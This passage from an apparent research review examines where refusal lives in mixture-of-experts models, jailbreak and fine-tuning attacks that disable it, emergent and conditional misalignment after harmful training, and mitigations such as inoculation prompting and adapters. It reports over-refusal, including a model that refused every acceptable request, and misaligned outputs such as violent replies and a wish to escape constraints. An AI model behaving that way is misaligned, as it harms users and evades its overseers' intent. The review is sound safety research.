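| Random experts in place of the selected ones | 100 / 100 | 34 / 84 | 73 / 54 |

Training only the router left the model less safe than before, so changing the route isn't enough if no expert gives the right response. Training only the selected experts produced most of the improvement. Liang and colleagues say that leaving out the router step weakens protection against other types of jailbreak, but their figures don't clearly support this. In OLMoE, harmlessness on the other types changed by between −6 and +8 points, and in one Qwen3 test it rose by 40. The router step more clearly reduces over-refusal in OLMoE.

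Training all the parameters against the story jailbreaks produced a model that refused every acceptable request in the test. It scored 1% in mathematics, probably because it refused the problems, not because it had lost the ability to do arithmetic. This model would have received a perfect score on a safety test that used only harmful prompts.

Randomly chosen experts learned to refuse as reliably as the selected ones. Liang and colleagues take this as another sign of the shortcut, but it also suggests that refusal isn't tied to particular experts, because training can put it in almost any group of them. The choice of experts mattered mainly for side effects, since over-refusal was much higher with random experts.

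Two further tests examined whether RASA's refusals are in the selected experts. Returning those experts to their original parameters cut harmlessness from 100% to 31%, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts cut it only to 92%. The comparison with random experts is of limited value because RASA never trained most of them, so restoring those changed nothing. In a better test, copying the retrained experts into the original model raised harmlessness from 10% to 74%. Most of the behaviour RASA added is therefore in the retrained experts, but these tests don't show where ordinary training puts such behaviour.

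In OLMoE, RASA also came closer to retraining the first four layers than to correcting a few specialized experts. It chose different experts for each batch of examples, and 86% to 96% of them were in those four layers. For each type of jailbreak it chose between 234 and 265 different experts overall, so it must have trained at least 200 of the 256 experts in those layers.

After RASA training on all three types of jailbreak together, OLMoE and Qwen3 gave harmless answers to at least 98% of prompts of each type. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics held up, but over-refusal rose from 17% to 24% in OLMoE and from 5% to 24% in Qwen3. An attack designed to avoid the retrained experts succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 60% against the model with all parameters fine-tuned. Attackers who adapted over a long conversation succeeded about half the time, even after Liang and colleagues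 extended the method to conversations.

### Router, experts or both

Two other studies show that neither the router nor the experts alone can fully explain refusal. In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that routing varies much more with the topic of a request than with whether the model refuses it, and that safety behaviour can change while routing stays nearly the same. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* reports the opposite case in OLMoE, where changing only the router exposed behaviour that tests on clean prompts missed.

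These results are compatible if refusal depends on the router and the experts matching, so that changing either can break it. This would also explain why SafeMoE can preserve refusals by keeping requests on their old routes, while RASA's router-only version can't create new refusals.

Researchers disagree about which layers matter most. Fayyaz and colleagues found safety-linked experts mainly in the middle layers, RASA selected experts near the start, and Kim and colleagues found the most drift in the upper layers. They measured different things, so all three could be right, but a developer couldn't use any one of these results to find everything involved in refusal.

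Refusal can also be localized in models that aren't mixtures of experts. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into versions without safety training. Refusal came mostly from the feed-forward parts rather than attention, and especially from layers 8 to 11. Adding more of the safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals of malicious prompts, so the blocks aren't independent parts whose effects add up.

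### Useful to defenders and attackers

Localized refusal is fragile, but it also gives developers something to monitor and repair. *RouteScan* (2026) proposes auditing models by their patterns of expert activity, without reading the prompts or answers, and reports that these patterns clearly separate harmful from benign requests. However, the paired requests in that comparison differed mainly in risk-related keywords, so the patterns may partly reflect vocabulary.

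If refusal depends heavily on some experts and the routes to them, a small change to either can disable it. Fine-tuning on harmless data can cause such a change by accident. The danger is greatest for open-weight models, because attackers can alter the experts and the routing directly. A company that keeps its weights private can block direct tampering, but if it lets customers fine-tune the model, it still has to check whether fine-tuning has weakened refusal.

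These experts also aren't a refusal module, since retraining them can make a model refuse acceptable requests too. Even a reliable refusal module would cover only part of what developers want from a model's values, because a model can refuse to help build a weapon and still give reckless financial advice.

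## Dense and mixture-of-experts models after the same harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can damage a model's values not only by removing refusals but also by causing emergent misalignment, which several teams have studied in mixtures of experts. Some found that these models barely change, while others found clear misalignment in some of the largest and sparsest ones. None of the teams compared a dense model with a mixture of experts that differed from it only in architecture, so factors other than architecture could explain each result.

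### Three models of different sparsity

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* describes fine-tuning three models on insecure code and on unsafe medical advice. Misalignment was lower in the sparser models, and the paper suggests using sparsity to contain it. But the models' published designs also differ in several other ways.

| Model | Experts used per token | Share used | Total parameters | Active parameters |
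|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 25% | 47 billion | 13 billion |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 12.5% | 21 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 6.25% | 31 billion | 3.3 billion |

Even if sparsity had no effect, three models would be perfectly ordered by sparsity one time in six by chance. Ranking them by active parameters gives the same order, so the result fits equally well with the idea that misalignment grows with computation per token. Mixtral is more than a year older than the other two models, and its developers trained it differently.

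The study also fine-tuned specific experts on misaligned data, and presents its findings as a possible direction for future work on containment. Training only chosen experts tests containment more directly than comparing whole models, because developers can freeze the rest of the model. However, the gradient isolation lemma covers only unused experts, so the trained ones could still affect conversations on other subjects.

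### Pairs of dense and sparse models

Yan, Xu and He (2025), in *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*, compared three dense models with mixture-of-experts models from the same developers. Before fine-tuning the models, they gave each one 300 malicious requests in 10 categories and measured how often it gave a harmful answer.

| Dense model | Harmful answers | Mixture of experts | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
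| Qwen3-4B | 10.8% | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75.8% | Mixtral 8x7B | 34.6% |
| Phi3-4B | 18.4% | Phi-3.5-MoE | 9.7% |

The mixtures of experts did better in every pair, but they also have roughly 7 to 10 times as many total parameters as the dense models. Another comparison in the paper includes Qwen3-32B, a dense model with about as many total parameters as Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the dense model gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time and the mixture of experts 7.4%. With reasoning switched on, the rates were 23.1% and 14.1%, so architecture may still matter in that mode. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control the comparison between released models.

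They then fine-tuned three dense models and three mixture-of-experts models on harmless mathematics problems, which made many of the models more willing to answer malicious requests. The table shows the change in percentage points for each of three sets of problems.

| Model | MATH401 | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | +12.2 | +10.5 | +8.7 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | −4.1 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
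| Phi3-4B (dense) | +1.5 | −0.6 | +5.8 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Mistral-7B (dense) | −2.6 | +2.5 | +11.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +4.0 | +4.8 | +14.2 |

On average, the dense models deteriorated more on all three sets. But Mixtral did worse than Mistral-7B on all three, and the mixture-of-experts model deteriorated less in only five of the nine comparisons. Three of those five involve the Qwen pair, whose models come from different generations. Without that pair, the mixture-of-experts models deteriorated more on two of the three sets. The experiment measured how willingly models answer malicious requests after harmless training, which is a different problem from emergent misalignment.

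To explain the apparent advantage, Yan and colleagues looked for neurons that models use both for mathematics and for malicious requests. They took 300 examples of each kind, found the 100 feed-forward neurons most commonly active on each, and checked which neurons were on both lists. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, 83.3% of layers had no shared neurons, while every layer of Qwen3-4B had some. Yan and colleagues suggest that the mixture-of-experts architecture keeps reasoning and safety more separate, so one interferes less with the other.

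However, a mixture-of-experts layer has far more neurons to choose from, which makes overlap less likely whatever the neurons do. If each list holds 100 neurons chosen at random from a layer with N neurons, the expected number on both lists is

100 × 100 / N

and the chance that none is on both is about e^(−10,000/N). A layer of Qwen3-4B has 9,728 feed-forward neurons, so random lists would share none about 36% of the time. A layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts with 768 neurons each, or 98,304 in total, and random lists would share none about 90% of the time. If Yan and colleagues made separate lists for each layer and drew on all its experts, the 83.3% they found is slightly less separation than chance would produce. They also say that confirming the roles of these neurons would take experiments that intervene on them.

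### A sparse hybrid that barely changed

The most thorough negative result comes from a small team at a London hackathon in January 2026. They fine-tuned Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano on the insecure-code examples from the original experiment. The model has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Besides experts, it has Mamba layers, which carry information forward in a compressed running state, whereas attention looks back at every earlier token.

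The team trained four versions of the model, using LoRA or full fine-tuning on either insecure or secure code. They tested the original model and 34 checkpoints saved during training on 24 questions, collecting 50 answers to each question from each model. Very few of the 42,000 answers were misaligned. The worst checkpoint, partway through LoRA training on insecure code, gave 7 misaligned answers out of 1,200, or about 0.6%. By the end of that run, the count had fallen to one.

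There were faint signs of an effect. Nine of the 10,800 answers from the version fully fine-tuned on insecure code expressed a wish to be free of constraints, while the secure-code versions and the original model gave no such answers. Eight of the nine were responses to prompts that asked for JSON, a structured data format. Other harmful answers, such as suggesting scams when filling in a code template, were about as common after fine-tuning on secure code, so the insecure code didn't cause them.

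The team trained each version only once, so another random seed might have given a different result. They used a language model to judge only nine of the 35 checkpoints. For the rest, they searched for keywords and read answers by hand, which could miss misaligned answers that were politely worded. They also had no dense model trained the same way for comparison.

Results from dense models suggest that Nemotron's near-zero rate isn't unusual. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight dense models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 13 harmful datasets. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the models averaged 0.00 on the eight questions from the original experiment, but a broader test showed a clear increase in discriminatory answers. A model can therefore change in ways those questions don't detect.

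One of the eight, Qwen3.8-27B, also combines Mamba-style layers with attention, and it barely changed on any of the 13 datasets. Its average rate of misaligned behaviour went from 13.5% to 13.7%. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA had little effect on this model because it left the components that mix information between tokens unchanged in 48 of the 64 layers. That can't fully explain the Nemotron result, since full fine-tuning could change every parameter and still had almost no effect. But the Qwen result shows that a hybrid can resist harmful training without experts.

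### Large mixtures of experts that did change

Schreiber and Goldstein found the clearest emergent misalignment in two mixture-of-experts models. They trained each of 12 open models separately on secure code and insecure code, with two random seeds for each. The models completed 240 unfinished sentences three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

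The table shows how much lower the average score was after fine-tuning on insecure code than after fine-tuning on secure code. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The active parameter counts come from the models' developers.

| Model | Architecture | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Mixture of experts | 671 | 37 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
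| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Mixture of experts | 671 | 37 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | Mixture of experts | 235 | 22 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| gpt-oss-120b | Mixture of experts | 120 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 70 | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Dense | 70 | 70 | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Mixture of experts | 30 | 3 | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Mixture of experts | 30 | 3 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
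| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture of experts | 20 | 4 | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 8 | 8 | 0.07 | not available |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dense | 8 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Dense | 4 | 4 | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant effect with both seeds. Sparsity didn't protect them. Qwen3-235B uses 8 of its 128 experts per token, the same share as the much smaller Qwen3-30B models, and DeepSeek-V3.1 uses 8 of 256 routed experts.

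After training on reckless medical advice, all 12 models became significantly misaligned on the same test, including the small mixture-of-experts models. This is partly expected because several of the test sentences concern people's safety, which is close to what the training data taught. Still, it is more evidence that a mixture-of-experts architecture alone is not enough to prevent harmful training from spreading.

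*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) tests another large mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which activates only about 4% of its parameters for each token. Its alignment score on the eight original questions was 88.8 out of 100 before fine-tuning, 83.5 after fine-tuning on secure code, and 53.5 after fine-tuning on insecure code. Qwen3-235B scored 93.1, 82.1 and 61.0 under the same three conditions.

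Costa and Vicente's results also cast some doubt on Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek finding. When Costa and Vicente fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, it answered most ordinary questions with code, whether the training code was secure or not. Its coherence score fell from 96.0 to 28.1 after training on secure code and to 7.4 after training on insecure code. Only 18 of the 240 answers from the model trained on insecure code could be scored for alignment. Costa and Vicente concluded that DeepSeek-V3.1 was generally sensitive to fine-tuning and left it out of their main analysis. Schreiber and Goldstein trained it less intensively, with 43 large updates instead of well over a thousand small ones, and excluded code from their scores. Their finding may therefore hold, but some of DeepSeek's misbehaviour could come from general damage to the model.

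### Size or architecture

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that size matters more than architecture. Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, the correlation between total parameters and the effect of fine-tuning was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for medical advice. They acknowledge that the correlation for code could depend on the two models with the largest effects, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or on differences between model families.

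A more basic problem is that the study's largest dense open model has 70 billion parameters, and every larger open model it tested is a mixture of experts. GPT-4o can't serve as a large dense comparison, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its architecture and the figure of 200 billion parameters is an outside estimate. The data therefore can't show whether a dense model with 235 or 671 billion parameters would have become more, less or about as misaligned as a mixture of experts of the same size. They do show that a mixture of experts can become badly misaligned.

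The correlation with size also depends on counting all of a mixture-of-experts model's parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein chose this measure because all the parameters might influence what a model learns in fine-tuning. But a model that uses 37 billion parameters on each token could equally count as a 37-billion-parameter model, and by that measure the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models are the largest in the study. One of them showed the effect with one of two seeds, and the other showed no harmful effect with either seed.

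Across the 12 open models, the correlation with model size, calculated from the table's averages, falls from about 0.8 to 0.4 when active parameters replace total parameters. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of size counts equally, the correlation falls only from about 0.7 to 0.6. With so few models, neither measure is clearly right.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size among models without experts. They measured each change as a share of how much worse the model could have become:

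Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r and r′ are the rates of a harmful behaviour before and after fine-tuning. A rise from 10% to 55% gives a Δ of 0.5. Averaged over the harmful behaviours and the datasets, Δ was 0.57 for the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3, 0.31 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and 0.08 for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points of general ability, so part of its Δ may reflect lost competence.

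Because dense models differ this much from one another, it's risky to attribute a difference between a few released models to their architecture. The developers' other training choices may matter more. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its Base version have the same architecture and number of parameters, but the Base version hasn't been trained as an assistant, and its average effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's study was about half that of DeepSeek-V3.1.

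### The amount of training

Two models can also differ in misalignment because one has learned more from the harmful data. Zhang and colleagues found that, in most of their runs, misalignment rose as the loss on the training data fell. A model that learns slowly could therefore look resistant to misalignment only because it has learned less.

This is a particular problem for comparisons with mixtures of experts. If a router uses 8 of 128 experts for each token and spreads the work evenly, each expert processes one sixteenth of the tokens. After the same number of examples, each expert has had much less training than the feed-forward network in a dense model.

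Schreiber and Goldstein tested how the amount of training matters by saving checkpoints every few steps. At each one, they measured how much of the insecure-coding task the model had learned and whether it was significantly less aligned than the matching secure-code model. They then looked for the last checkpoint with no significant difference in alignment.

| Model and seed | Last safe step, out of 40 | Share of the task learned |
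|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 28 | 87% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last safe checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore describe emergent misalignment as a result of overtraining that developers can usually avoid by stopping training early. In the table, the sparse DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned much sooner than the dense Llama model, so the results don't suggest that sparse models simply take longer to become misaligned.

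Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found no learning-rate schedule that gave clearly better alignment at the same training loss. The two findings may be compatible, because a model can learn to write insecure code reliably before its training loss stops falling. The loss can keep falling as the model becomes more confident and copies the details of the examples more closely. Stopping early would then keep the skill but leave the training loss higher.

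A checkpoint chosen by early stopping may still be slightly misaligned, because a difference that isn't statistically significant isn't necessarily zero. Some misalignment may also appear only under certain prompts. When a system prompt encouraged bad behaviour, 43% to 48% of the early-stopped Qwen3-235B's completions were misaligned, close to the 52% to 53% after full training and well above the 21% to 27% after training on secure code. Early stopping worked better for DeepSeek-V3.1. When told to be evil, it gave 45% misaligned completions, compared with 74% after full training and 36% after training on secure code.

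Stopping early worked poorly with medical advice. Misalignment appeared after only about 39% of the total drop in loss, and no model could learn 90% of the task by this measure while staying aligned.

### Learning rates and optimizers

The size of each training step also matters. OpenAI doesn't give customers access to GPT-4o's intermediate checkpoints, so Schreiber and Goldstein tried training it at 3% of the default learning rate instead. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, while the gap in alignment between the secure and insecure versions shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. Since one setting can remove three quarters of the effect in a single model, a comparison of architectures can easily go wrong when the settings suit one model better than another.

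The settings varied widely across these studies. Schreiber and Goldstein chose a separate learning rate for each open model, so the effects of learning rate could be confused with those of model size. Costa and Vicente used a learning rate 20 times as high as Domingues and colleagues did, though the scaling of the adapters may also have differed. Such differences might help explain why results for the same model conflict. For example, in Schreiber and Goldstein's test, gpt-oss-20b did no worse after training on insecure code than on secure code, but Minegishi and colleagues found that it gave many more misaligned answers after training on insecure code.

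The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters, could affect dense models and mixtures of experts differently. Under plain gradient descent, an expert that receives a gradient one tenth as large moves one tenth as far. Most language-model training uses a version of the Adam optimizer, which makes the update

θ ← θ − ηm / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If an expert's gradient is consistently one tenth as large, m and √v are too, so the step stays about the same size. Adam can therefore undo some of the protection that an expert gets from processing few of the harmful tokens. This effect would be weaker for experts whose gradients are erratic, because positive and negative values cancel in m. A mixture-of-experts model's resistance to harmful training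 might therefore depend on the optimizer.

Even with the same settings, LoRA can be a different intervention in each architecture. Nemotron's rank-32 adapters had 883 million parameters, or 2.7% of the model. Rank-32 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices of Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model of similar total size, would have about 270 million, or 0.8%. The sparse model has more adapter parameters to train, but most of those attached to its experts are inactive on any given token.

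### An experiment that could separate the causes

To separate sparsity from size, researchers would need to train a family of models from scratch on the same text and then give them all the same assistant training. The family should include dense models of several sizes, and mixtures of experts that vary in both total size and the share of parameters used for each token. The results could then be fitted to a simple equation:

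misalignment = a + b log T + c log s

T is the total number of parameters and s is the share used for each token, which is 1 for a dense model. The number of active parameters is A = sT, so log T = log A − log s, and the same equation can be written as

misalignment = a + b log A + (c − b) log s

No experiment can estimate separate effects for total size, active size and sparsity, because any two of them determine the third. Whether sparsity protects a model can also depend on which dense model it is compared with.

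As an invented example, suppose b is 2 percentage points and c is 1, using base-10 logarithms. A mixture of experts that uses a tenth of its parameters would then give 1 percentage point fewer misaligned answers than a dense model of the same total size. But it would give 1 point more than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, because it has ten times as many parameters in total. A company with a fixed budget for running the model would probably care more about the second comparison.

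The EMO experiments included a dense model and a standard mixture of experts trained on the same data, so matched models are feasible at a small scale. Bad advice would be better training data than insecure code, which often has little effect on small models. In Haseeb and Tahir's study, bad advice strongly affected a dense model with only 3 billion parameters.

Each model would need a matching run on harmless data, several random seeds, and a range of learning rates and optimizers. Researchers should compare the models once they have learned the harmful task equally well, rather than after the same number of steps. They should also use full fine-tuning as well as LoRA, check the models' coherence and ability, and include test prompts that resemble the training data.

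A second set of runs could show whether the experts themselves keep the harm from spreading. In some runs, researchers would freeze the attention layers, shared experts and router and train only the routed experts. In others, they would do the reverse. If misalignment spread widely only when the shared parts were trained, developers could limit it by freezing those parts, and making a model sparser would not be enough alone.

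## Adapters as containers for learned traits

Adapters come closer than experts to being removable modules. Training an adapter leaves the model's original weights unchanged, so deleting the adapter restores the original behaviour on every prompt, including untested ones.

But developers who want to keep the new skills have to leave the adapter attached. Nothing in an adapter's design limits the subjects it affects, even if the adapter is small.

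### Why a small adapter can have broad effects

In the smallest LoRA adapter, which has rank 1, A is a single row of numbers, a, and B is a single column, b. Leaving out the scaling constant, the adapter adds the following to its weight matrix's output for an input x:

change = b(a · x)

The change always points along b, and the dot product a · x sets its size. An adapter that affected only medical answers would need a · x to be close to zero on all other text. Training only on medical examples does nothing to push it toward zero there. For example, if a · x averaged 2 on medical text and 1.5 on financial text (invented numbers), the adapter would change the model three quarters as much on financial text as on medical text.

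This helps explain how Turner, Soligo and colleagues could use one rank-1 adapter on one weight matrix to make up to 21.5% of a model's answers misaligned. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) then trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of four different ranks. The lowest-rank adapter caused the most misalignment.

| Adapter rank | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose answers |
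|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The last column matters because the larger adapters answered more questions with code, which could hide misalignment. Full fine-tuning caused even less misalignment. Across four random seeds, it made 0.3% of answers misaligned, compared with 3.4% for rank-32 adapters.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a malicious persona that the model already has, which makes insecure code somewhat more likely. However, they trained each adapter in the table only once, and the rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data more closely than the rank-1 adapters, so rank may not be the only cause. In the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, misalignment stayed at about 2% or less at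 every rank.

Extra capacity didn't help when models were trained on bad medical advice. Their answers were misaligned 25.1% of the time with a rank-32 adapter and 22.1% with full fine-tuning. This may explain why Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who trained on bad advice, also found misalignment with full fine-tuning. So developers can't count on any particular adapter size to keep a harmful lesson narrow.

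### Inoculation prompting

Another approach is to reduce how much of the unwanted trait the model needs to learn. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems that had been rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitalization.

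The likely reason is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the loss is −log p. The slope of the loss with respect to that token's score, the number that softmax turns into a probability, is

slope = p − 1

Suppose a Spanish word has a probability of 0.1 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The instruction lowers the loss from 2.3 to 0.1 and changes the slope from −0.9 to −0.1, so the example pushes the model towards Spanish only a ninth as hard. The capital letters still have a low probability, so the model still learns to use them.

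The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause it: insecure code, reward hacking, and harmless answers expressing odd tastes in art and music. Misalignment fell substantially in all three. In the insecure-code test, a placebo prompt that resembled an effective one but didn't mention faulty code had no such effect, so the prompt's meaning mattered.

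Drake and Eberstadt found more direct evidence for this explanation by nudging the model's activations towards the misaligned persona and measuring how the loss changed. The loss fell more steeply on insecure code than on secure code, and nudging them in a random direction made almost no difference. Training on insecure code therefore rewards the persona. They then added a prompt presenting the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. The rate of misaligned answers from the model with a rank-32 adapter fell from 4.75% to zero (0 of 800 answers), and two more seeds also gave none.

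Inoculation can also suppress what developers want to teach. Tan and colleagues found that their models kept the narrow behaviour in the training data even without the prompt. In Drake and Eberstadt's test, however, the share of the model's coherent code that was insecure fell from about 28% to 10%. Such a loss would matter if the narrow behaviour were a useful skill.

Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting to train Claude. According to *Conditional misalignment*, Anthropic reported that the method reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in a realistic reinforcement learning set-up.

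### When a suppressed trait returns

During inoculation, the unwanted trait always appears alongside the inoculation prompt. The model may therefore learn to show the trait whenever it sees something similar to that prompt, instead of not learning the trait. Conditional misalignment is misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains certain cues, which may themselves be harmless.

Diluting harmful data with harmless examples can have the same result. *Conditional misalignment* describes a GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when a system prompt required the answer as a Python string.

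The paper also revises a result from the original insecure-code experiment, in which models did not seem misaligned after training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. When test questions mentioned preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on the same data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

Inoculated models can respond to even less predictable cues. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions asked for answers in a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format.

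The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time when tested without a system prompt. Excluding one model in which inoculation had failed, the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

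A model that misbehaves under its original inoculation prompt may not have a hidden trait, because even a model never trained on harmful data might obey a prompt to be malicious. Harmless prompts are a better test. GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code also gave misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompt had no such effect on the original model.

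*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought a trait back more strongly when they produced activations closer to those from the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted the effect better than the wording alone. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that ordinary fine-tuning has similar effects on prompts with similar activations.

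Some training choices reduce the problem. *Conditional misalignment* reports that when GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers it had written itself, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. The same change didn't help Qwen3-32B. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on another model's reasoning as well as its answers lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on the same answers without the reasoning lowered it to 6.3%, so the reasoning explains only part of the improvement.

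Any fixed prompt in training also creates a difference between training and testing. Riché and Warncke found earlier that a fixed training prompt can make any trait conditional on that prompt, including traits it doesn't describe. Inoculation can therefore look selective partly because the model fails to apply its training without the familiar prompt. Tan and colleagues' placebo result shows that this doesn't always happen, but the possibility is still a reason to test inoculation against irrelevant prompts.

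All of these experiments tested inoculation with prompts, but some of the models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, learned through LoRA adapters. An adapter can therefore contain a trait that standard tests miss.

### Preventative steering

Developers can also supply the unwanted trait through the model's activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced this method, preventative steering, in 2025. It starts with a persona vector, the difference between the model's average activations in answers that show a trait and in answers that don't:

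v = average(h with the trait) − average(h without the trait)

During fine-tuning, developers add a multiple of this vector to the residual stream:

h ← h + cv

Developers add a vector for the trait during training and remove it before deployment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data. The vector therefore works like an inoculation prompt, but without any text for the model to associate with the trait.

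Pushing the model away from the trait during training, which may seem more natural, can strengthen the trait instead. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a misalignment direction while fully fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice, and misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. In the 32-billion-parameter version, they rose from 19.2% to 28.4%. Subtracting random directions didn't raise misalignment in either model. The increases probably occurred because training moved the model further towards misalignment to offset the subtraction, and this extra movement remained after the subtraction stopped.

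Nadaf's method avoided this problem by removing the persona directions completely instead of subtracting a fixed amount, so the model couldn't compensate. Drake and Eberstadt also tried removing their direction completely while training a rank-32 adapter on insecure code. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. They didn't report this test for bad medical advice, where subtraction had backfired.

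### How inoculation adapters work

An inoculation adapter supplies the unwanted trait through trained weights. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe three steps:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze this adapter and attach it to the model. Train a new task adapter on data that contain both the wanted and unwanted traits.
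3. Discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with only the task adapter.

If U is the frozen inoculation adapter's contribution to a weight matrix and T is the task adapter's, the model uses

W + U + T in training, and W + T in deployment.

Only T can change during the second step. Because U already produces the unwanted trait, the model predicts that part of the training data well from the start, so learning the trait in T would reduce the loss less. In most of the team's tests, attaching the inoculation adapter lowered the initial loss. Riché and colleagues also suggest that anything T still learns about the trait may build on what U does, and so stop working once U is removed.

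For example, the team wanted Qwen2.5-7B to learn French from answers that gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. They first trained an inoculation adapter on 5,000 general conversations that another model had rewritten to be egregiously misaligned. They then trained a task adapter on the French sports advice, with the inoculation adapter attached and frozen. After they discarded the inoculation adapter, the model still spoke French and showed less emergent misalignment than a model trained with an inoculation prompt.

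The basic method applies the inoculation adapter at full strength to every token, even where the unwanted trait is irrelevant. The gated version learns when to weaken it. For each token, a gate looks at the layer's input x and produces a number between 0 and 1 for each rank of the adapter:

g = σ(Gx + c)

Here G and c are trainable parameters, and the function σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. If A_U and B_U are the inoculation adapter's two matrices, its contribution becomes

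B_U(g ⊙ A_U x)

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number. The gates start half open and learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter, so that they can settle before the task adapter has learned much.

The complementary-gated version also weakens the task adapter wherever the inoculation adapter is strong:

B_U(g ⊙ A_U x) + B_T((1 − g) ⊙ A_T x)

If a gate value is 0.8, that rank of the inoculation adapter works at 80% strength, while the matching rank of the task adapter works at 20% and receives a smaller gradient. The gates act somewhat like a router with two experts. Developers later discard both the inoculation adapter and the gates, so the task adapter runs at full strength in deployment after learning at partial strength.

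### Results in nine set-ups

Riché and colleagues tested the method on nine pairs of traits. The unwanted traits range from writing styles to emergent misalignment, so only some of the tests concern values.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
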